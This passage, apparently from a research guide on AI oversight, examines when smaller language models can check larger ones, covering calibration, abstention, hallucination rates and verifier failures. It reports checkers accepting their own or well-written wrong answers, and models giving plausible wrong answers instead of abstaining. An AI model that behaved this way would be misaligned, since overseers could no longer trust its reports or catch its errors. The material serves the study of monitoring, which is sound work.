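The order of the answer options can matter a lot. On Jigsaw, Qwen's 4B model also beat the 32B one, by 40 questions to 10 in the repeat run. When Saxena and colleagues swapped the two options, the split became 29 to 20, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With the options swapped, flagging disagreements would catch 64% of the larger model's errors and wrongly flag 19% of its correct answers, compared with 77% and 12% in the original run. The smaller model's net advantage stayed positive in every reordering they tried, and for one pair it grew.

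Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect, cutting the smaller model's median net advantage across the 375 reversals from 8 to 0. Only 96 were still reversals, and in 101 cases the larger model was now ahead by at least 5. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of this change, since the researchers had chosen the cases using the original answers. Reasoning also made the smaller model worse in 251 cases.

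The reversals that survived mostly involved visual perception. Nearly half of the reversals survived on MME and BLINK, which test visual perception, compared with only 8% on the large MMMU set, which tests university-level knowledge. Visual perception tasks are therefore a better place to look for a smaller model that can check a larger one.

An overseer can give the two models different prompts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, advise using each model's own best settings. They found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could change accuracy by up to 15 points. A fair comparison might therefore let the large model reason before answering and ask the small one for just the answer.

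A limit on answer length can make a smaller model wrongly appear better than a larger one in two ways. If cut-off answers count as wrong, the model that writes more loses marks. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), Intern-S1-mini reached its 512-token reasoning limit in 62% to nearly 100% of test calls. If cut-off answers are excluded instead, a model's score can rise, because the hard questions tend to need the longest answers. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a 1.5B model scored 47.3% on the full set of 150 maths problems, but 67.9% on the 78 left after cut-off answers were excluded. Comparing the higher figure with a larger model's score on all 150 could make the small model look better than it is.

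Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, is harder to rule out. A small model that has memorised the answers may beat a larger one that hasn't, but the advantage will disappear on new questions. Contamination can also hide a real reversal by helping the larger model, a possibility Saxena and colleagues could not rule out. The best protection is to use questions written after both models were trained.

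### When the larger model is larger only in name

The 30B-A3B model in the Jigsaw example is a *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 30 billion parameters in total but uses about 3 billion per token, fewer than the 4B model that outperformed it.

Mixture-of-experts models produced a disproportionate number of reversals. When Saxena and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the larger model had at least twice as many active parameters, they found reversals in 239 of 8,214 comparisons (2.9%), compared with 6.1% of the comparisons they excluded. Eleven of the 13 subtasks with reversals in several families still had them, so mixtures of experts don't explain the whole effect.

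The two models may also differ in some way besides size that explains the advantage. In 104 of the 375 reversals, they had different kinds of vision encoder, the component that processes images. This matters less to an overseer than to a researcher studying scale, since an advantage is useful whatever its cause. But the advantage may not carry over to a different pair of models of the same sizes.

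### The brevity study

Hakim's 115 problems do badly on these checks. Hakim cites the small models' advantage on all 115 as evidence that the effect is systematic, but included a problem only if the small models' average score on it was more than 5 points higher than the large models'. The significance tests have the same flaw because they use the same selected problems.

It is also unclear which models counted as large. The appendix reports 11 large models, all with at least 70 billion parameters, but the list of models includes only four of that size, all of them Llamas. In the follow-up experiment on brevity, models with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters counted as large. The large models were chosen partly because they tended to overexplain, and Hakim calls the resulting two-thirds cut in the gap an upper bound.

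The effect of brevity varied between benchmarks. The small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from leading by 27.3 to trailing by 15.9 on science questions from MMLU. The claim that brevity reverses the ranking is based on these two results, which come from at most 13 and 11 problems respectively. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3.

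Hakim attributes large models' mistakes to overly long answers, but the scoring may also have contributed. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and any answer the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. The large models' median answer in the follow-up was only 197 tokens, so the limit can't have affected most of them, but Hakim doesn't report how many reached it.

The prompts also differed in more than length. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for a letter and a one-sentence explanation. The improvement may therefore come partly from answers being easier to score. BoolQ fits this explanation, because its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and brevity didn't help there. The scoring program read 98.5% of a random sample of 200 answers correctly, but problems on which it misread the large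 models' answers would be especially likely to end up among the 115.

The most promising problems left for a small checker are the 34 from BoolQ, where brief answers didn't narrow the gap. The small model's advantage on them would need to be confirmed on new questions.

### Choose on one set, confirm on another

An overseer who wants to confirm a reversal can proceed as follows:

1. Split the questions into two sets before looking at any results, and search for reversals in the first set only.
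2. Still on the first set, find the best prompt for the larger model. Let it reason, show it a solved example and give it room to finish. Then do the same for the smaller model, and drop any reversal that disappears.
3. Fix both prompts and run the models on the second set, with the answer options in a random order.
4. Apply McNemar's test, correcting for the number of reversals carried over from the first set, and check that the smaller model is well above chance.

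This halves the number of questions available for each step, but a large advantage will still show. If the Jigsaw result is real, 75 questions should give a split of about 22 to 5, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries.

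## Which models know when they are likely to be wrong

The 4B model in the Jigsaw example beat a larger one but still got 24 of 150 questions wrong. Its objections would be more useful if it gave low confidence to its wrong answers. Larger models are not always better at this, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers measure confidence by either asking the model for a number or reading the probability it assigns to its answer.

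The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is their average confidence and acc_b is the share that are right. An invented example with 100 answers:

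| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 10.5 points. The choice of bins affects the result, so ECEs from different studies may not be comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width.

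A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table is right 73% of the time. If it gave every answer 73% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors. With the confidence levels in the table, a reviewer who checked its 20 least confident answers would find 8 errors, compared with about 5 in a random 20.

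AUROC measures this second ability by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 50%. AUROC usually matters more than ECE to an overseer. With enough labelled examples, the overseer can learn that a model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, but this correction doesn't help if right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

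### Wrong answers and abstentions

Under *selective answering*, a model may abstain by saying that it doesn't know, so its accuracy no longer determines how many wrong answers it gives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table's first three columns give the paper's figures, and the last two follow from them.

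| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |

The *hallucination rate* here follows the definition of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate here is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, though some other studies define it as the share of all responses that are wrong. The two models have nearly the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates. Calibration is separate from both measures, since a model that never abstains can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives its guesses low confidence.

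A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers more reliable, either. *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 difficult factual questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest tier, got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. These figures imply that Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Haiku abstained far more often, but if partly right answers are excluded, it was right about 42% of the time when it answered, compared with about 44% for GPT-5.

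### How calibration changed with training

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. They gave each model questions with lettered options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters with how often it was right. The larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases.

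*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, explains why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the outputs it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training should remove the error. The argument requires only that the model can make this adjustment, which suggests that small models should be calibrated too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this. It groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and finds that base models with a billion parameters or fewer are well calibrated and that size makes no significant difference.

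Later training often makes a model's calibration worse. Plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a similar loss in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its calibration was still fairly good after fine-tuning on instructions, but poor after further training on preferences between pairs of answers.

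GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at that probability were right 55% of the time.

An overseer can sometimes correct a model's poorly calibrated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human ratings by raising its temperature to 2.5, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The same setting worked on three tests. But a correction that works on one task may fail on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the best temperature for correcting Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was 0.97 on ARC, a set of science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

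Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how often models avoid answering questions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models and those with more training on instructions or human feedback gave more correct answers. But they also avoided fewer questions, with GPT-4 almost never avoiding one, and a larger share of their failures were wrong answers rather than avoidance.

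The models didn't reliably decline to answer more often as questions got harder. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. A model that gives a plausible wrong answer instead of abstaining therefore makes a human overseer's job harder.

This isn't good evidence that the smaller models knew their limits, though. Models without the extra training mostly "avoided" a question by producing text that nobody could read as an answer. That made their failures easier to notice, but it didn't show that they recognized their ignorance. The study also left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques, so it provides little evidence about today's leading models.

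### Why models guess, and why a small one might not need to

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing partly on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

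They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing at 50% confidence has an expected score of −4.

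This incentive doesn't depend on a model's size, and OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, but one that knows some has to work out how confident to be. OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

The argument is convincing for subjects the small model knows nothing about, but the model can't catch errors on those subjects. A useful checker has to know part of the subject, and then it faces the same problem as the larger model. Knowing its limits would mainly help the small model avoid false alarms.

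Results from *ConfidenceBench* fit this distinction. Its 200 multiple-choice questions include some whose answers a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the worst calibration of the 15 models tested, but it was slightly underconfident on these questions. Its overconfidence came mostly from puzzles about moving objects and questions about the exact words in well-known books, where a plausible guess is easy to mistake for knowledge.

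### Abstention and size in 2026

How often a model abstains seems to depend more on its training than on its size. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with parameter count among open models, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, there are low hallucination rates at both ends of the size range. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. But when it answers, it is right about 87% of the time.

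Models of about the same size can also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models to describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%, so Llama gave wrong descriptions 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%.

Some of this caution is indiscriminate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made something up 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate, so an overseer should also test a cautious small model on questions it should be able to answer.

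### Confidence and size in 2026

The best evidence for small models comes from *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), which tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the simplest of its nine methods, the model writes an answer and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes".

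| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, Ministral | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 36.5% | 70.8% | 57.2% |
| MMLU | 55.8% | 34.9% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 42.2% | 20.2% | 63.9% | 65.2% |

Ministral was far less accurate, but on MMLU and MedMCQA its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. When Kapikiran and colleagues compared each model's best method, its lead grew to 71.9% versus 62.2% on MMLU and 73.6% versus 67.0% on MedMCQA. In Ministral's best method on these benchmarks, the model writes four answers, picks one, and evaluates whether it is correct. It also estimates the probability that none of the four is right, which the researchers subtract from its confidence. The percentages above are probably a little too high for both models, because the researchers chose the best methods using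 the same questions on which they report the results.

Each model was also judging its own answers, so the two faced different tasks. A weak model makes more blatant mistakes, which are easier to spot. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when smaller models had written them. Ministral's AUROC may therefore partly reflect how blatant its mistakes were.

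By contrast, *ConfidenceBench* found that within each generation of Claude and Gemini models it tested, the larger model had a better *Brier score*. This score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.103, and Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Flash-Lite did worse than guessing at random among the four options with 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875.

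The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 60% confidence scores 0.24, and one that gives every answer 80% scores 0.16. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from knowing more answers. Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in score, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a marginally better Brier score.

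ECE can favour larger models for a similar reason. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on every task. Larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was closer to that range, not because they were better at expressing doubt. This fits *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

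Other results from 2026 are less clear-cut. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the wording of prompts and found that confidence estimates improved mildly with size, but inconsistently across models and methods. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), the largest models were the best calibrated on factual relations, but every model above a billion parameters was well calibrated with its best method. Overall, larger models more often have lower calibration error, but it is much less certain that they are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Size is too weak a guide for choosing a checker, so an overseer has to measure both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on the task in question.

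### Putting a small model's confidence to use

An overseer can ignore a checker's objections when the checker is unsure. In the earlier example, the two models were right on 80% and 60% of yes/no questions and erred independently, so 27% of the checker's objections were right. Over 1,000 questions, the checker would catch 120 errors and raise 320 false alarms.

Now suppose the small model is 90% confident on 250 of the questions, and right on 90% of those, but only guessing on the other 750. If the overseer used only the flags on the 250, they would catch 45 errors and raise 20 false alarms, so 69% of the flags would be right. Ignoring the guesses would lose 75 catches but avoid 300 false alarms.

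This works only if the generator makes enough errors on questions where the small model is confident. It may not, because those questions may be easy for both models. If the generator got only 10 of the 250 wrong instead of 50, the flags would catch 9 errors and raise 24 false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct would be back to 27%. A well-calibrated small model is most useful on a reversal, where it can be confident and right about things the larger model gets wrong.

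A small model can also answer routine questions itself and send only its low-confidence items to a larger model or a person. The overseer needs labelled examples from the same task to set the threshold. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict which questions it could answer. When trained on trivia alone, the model made these predictions with an AUROC of 86% on new trivia questions but only 61% on a task where it had to supply the last word of a passage. Training it on that task and two others as well raised the AUROC on the last-word task to 85%.

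Small base models can also help to correct a larger model's confidence, since they often keep the calibration that later training removes. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Gemma-3-12B to reduce GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% without labelled answers. This reduction alone doesn't show that GPT-4o's confidence became better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

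### Confidence in another model's answer

The evidence so far concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but a checker may have to judge another model's, and its confidence can change with the apparent author. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A confidence threshold set using a checker's own answers may therefore be wrong for the generator's answers.

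Models may also have some knowledge specific to their own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which questions the other could. The difference was small, probably because much of what a model learns in this kind of training is how hard a question is for any model.

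Judging is sometimes easier than answering. In *PhantomBench*, models made up a meaning for an invented concept 33.4% of the time, but gave a wrong answer only 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether such a concept existed. But a small checker has to judge a larger model's answers, and errors in those are harder for it to spot than errors in its own answers. Its AUROC on its own answers therefore probably overstates how well it will do as a checker. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by having the small model answer the question before it sees the larger model's answer, and then comparing the two.

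## Whether a weaker model can check a stronger one

Recognising a mistake in another model's work is a different skill from producing the right answer. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured both skills on tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal. Small models could often complete these tasks given enough attempts, but they were much worse at recognising which attempts had succeeded. When choosing among attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on one benchmark, they recovered 41–45% of the difference between a random choice and a perfect one, while the larger GLM-5.2 recovered 65%. An overseer therefore has to test a small model's checking directly, even if its answers are good.

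### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Finding a number that satisfies x³ − 4x = 15 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 3 by substituting it: 27 − 12 = 15. Some other kinds of answers are also easy to check. A checker can run code on examples with known results (*unit tests*), or see whether one line of a proof follows from the line before.

Checking facts offers no such shortcut. To reject the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a checker has to know that the capital is Canberra, which is what it would need to know to answer the question itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helped most with maths and logic puzzles, and less with questions that depend on general or scientific knowledge. The same problem can arise with images. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026)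 point out in *Verification Mirage* that a proposed reading of a medical scan gives the checker a hypothesis but not the evidence to test it, so the checker may have to read the scan from scratch.

A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall, though. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score for only 50% of games, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. This comparison makes checking look better than it is, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time and a guessed score almost never is. Still, a small model may be able to spot errors about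 facts that it could not have supplied.

Two other results from these experiments are less encouraging. Smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which lowers their catch rate. And when Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker might therefore accept an outdated answer that it would never give itself.

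### The generation–verification gap

The *generation–verification gap* measures how much a checker improves a generator's output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the checker accepts (or, more generally, from giving more weight to the ones it rates highly). If the generator is right with probability *p*, and the checker has catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *a*, then

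gap = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − c)] − p

The earlier checker caught 60 of 100 errors and wrongly flagged 90 of 900 correct outputs. It accepted 810 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so 95.3% of what it accepted was right, 5.3 points more than the 90% before checking. Accepted outputs are more accurate than the original set whenever the checker's catch rate is higher than its false alarm rate.

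Song and colleagues calculate the gap question by question, sampling 128 answers to each, so the checker has to tell good answers from bad ones to the same question. Lu and colleagues use a similar measure but pool all the questions, so a checker can do well just by rejecting answers to hard questions. Rejecting those answers can still help an overseer decide which outputs to review.

Evidence from 2024 favoured large checkers. Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families check their own answers to maths problems. With the most reliable prompts, the improvement from checking, as a share of the improvement possible, rose steadily with training compute, while the smallest models gained nothing. When one model checked another's answers, the improvement grew with the checker's training compute and shrank with the generator's. Having a smaller model check a larger one sometimes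 brought no improvement.

A small model can fail to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2's 72B model solved 8.8%, and filtering its own answers raised its accuracy by 17 points. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models gained essentially nothing from filtering. On a set of trivia questions, filtering gained less than one point for every size of Qwen-2.

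Later work has complicated both findings. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that a gap does exist for facts a model has only partly learned. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained little from checking their own answers, despite being stronger, probably because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any errors left in a reasoning model's answer are ones it already missed when checking, so a second check has to come from another source to add much.

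### Problem difficulty, generator strength and checker strength

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what makes checking succeed. It tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and checker. The problem set had 2,347 problems in maths, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about written passages. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and a problem's difficulty was measured by the average success rate across models. The checkers then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, half right and half wrong where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and never saw the official answer.

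Checkers were less likely to reject correct answers as problems got easier, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend. This seems to be because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability question because it had worked out 1/5. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake of this kind.

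The generator's strength mainly affected the catch rate, which was much lower for stronger generators. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared catch rates on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the pattern doesn't arise because stronger generators fail only on harder problems.

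Weaker generators more often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach a final answer. Stronger ones tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. In one problem, the task is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Only 2 is even, so the sum is even if both numbers are 2 (1 case in 36) or both are odd (25 in 36), which gives 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but counted the odd sums as even and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this wrong but well-written solution, even though it could evidently solve the problem.

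Stronger checkers were generally better, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problem. The researchers scored checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely rose at all. On easy problems, two checkers that could both solve nearly everything could still differ by about 10 points in balanced accuracy.

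Some checkers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions with three options. This can happen when a checker answers the question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If its own answer is always wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model that checks this way is therefore dangerous on questions it usually gets wrong.

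GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B as a checker on very easy or very hard problems, or when the generator was strong. Neither helped much in those cases, so the small gap is only weak support for using small checkers. On the reasoning questions, with the strongest generator compared, the 7B model caught a larger share of wrong answers than GPT-4o, but both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o accepted more of the correct answers, which kept it slightly ahead on balanced accuracy, so the 7B model may just have been more inclined to reject answers.

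Checking worked best when the checker was stronger than the model it checked, but an overseer of leading models needs the reverse. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2's 9B model trailed the 27B model by 10.3 points before checking and by 2.5 points with GPT-4o as the checker.

### Checking itself, its family or an outsider

Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The benefit was usually smallest for self-checking and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions were more similar to their own.

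These averages don't isolate the effect of model family. When a strong model checks models from other families, most of them are weaker than it is, and weaker models make more obvious mistakes. This may explain some of the advantage of checking across families.

Jin and colleagues had six small models that read medical images judge the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each generator's errors were. Every model still favoured its own mistakes, with odds of accepting them 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for comparable mistakes by other models. A model that would accept another's error half the time would accept a comparable error of its own about 70–90% of the time.

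Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again doesn't fix this. In 79% of cases, the model repeated its original mistake or gave a compatible answer. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the model a more specific question. The model first identified the visual detail that distinguishes the proposed answer from a rival one. It then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and what it saw determined which answer was accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that kept the checker's judgement independent of the proposed answer. An overseer could use the same procedure with a small outside checker, which would have to see one detail correctly instead of solving the whole problem.

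An outside checker still has to be good enough. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each maths or science problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker could overrule the most common one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always taking the most common answer.

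| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same small model, structured checklist | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| A stronger model, structured checklist | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| The same stronger model, reasoning freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

With the same prompt and the same answers to choose from, self-checking made results worse, while the stronger checker improved them. The checker was a different model from the generator as well as a stronger one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different but weaker model would help. The gains may be slightly inflated, because half the problems were altered versions that the researchers kept only if the stronger checker had solved them. On the unaltered problems, the gains with the checklist were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

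Agrawal and colleagues predicted both outcomes from a simple rule about odds. Applied to a single output, the rule is that a flagged output is more likely to be wrong than right only if

catch rate / false alarm rate > p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the generator's accuracy. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the checker's catch rate has to be more than 4 times its false alarm rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times. Few weak checkers will meet that second standard, so their flags should usually send an output to a person instead of overruling the generator.

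*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a small study, tested a cheap model from another developer as a reviewer of a strong model's work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better at finding the errors than a fresh session of Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a top-tier model, together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models.

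This is weak evidence against using small models as checkers. The records of the Claude reviews lack the model's raw output, and Flash belongs to an older generation than the other two models. The errors were also planted, so Claude had no particular reason to miss them. A different model might have had more of an advantage in finding mistakes that Claude had made itself.

Size does not reliably predict checking ability either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7B Qwen model was much better than a 1.5B one at judging its own answers to science questions, with an AUROC of about 0.89 against 0.77. But an 8B DeepSeek model, about as large as the better Qwen, was not a strong self-checker. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found no consistent improvement with scale, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026)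 found that checking ability varied with the model, the subject and how the researchers asked for a verdict.

### Smaller models as proof checkers

The most encouraging results for smaller checkers come from mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on proofs of Olympiad-level problems, written by other models and graded by human experts. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small difference given how much the models differ in size. But the smaller models changed their verdict more often when asked about the same proof again.

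The weaker models also missed more errors, with a catch rate that was on average 13.3 points lower than the leading models'. Their false alarm rate was about the same or lower. Sometimes a checker repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing argument itself and didn't mark the proof down for the gap.

Better prompts fixed much of this. Naik and colleagues had an AI agent search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. The agent produced 12 prompts, and for nearly every proof at least one of them led the model to the actual error. One prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject the proof if the repair was more than trivial.

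Such prompts raised too many false alarms when used alone, in some cases on more than a third of correct proofs. The researchers therefore combined 12 verdicts from a new set of eight prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, similar to that of the leading models.

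The comparison isn't quite even, because the leading models gave a single verdict and might also have improved with 12. But it shows that a small model can be capable of checking a proof and still need careful prompting to do it. Training can also help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at checking another model's.

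### Making a strong model's work easier to check

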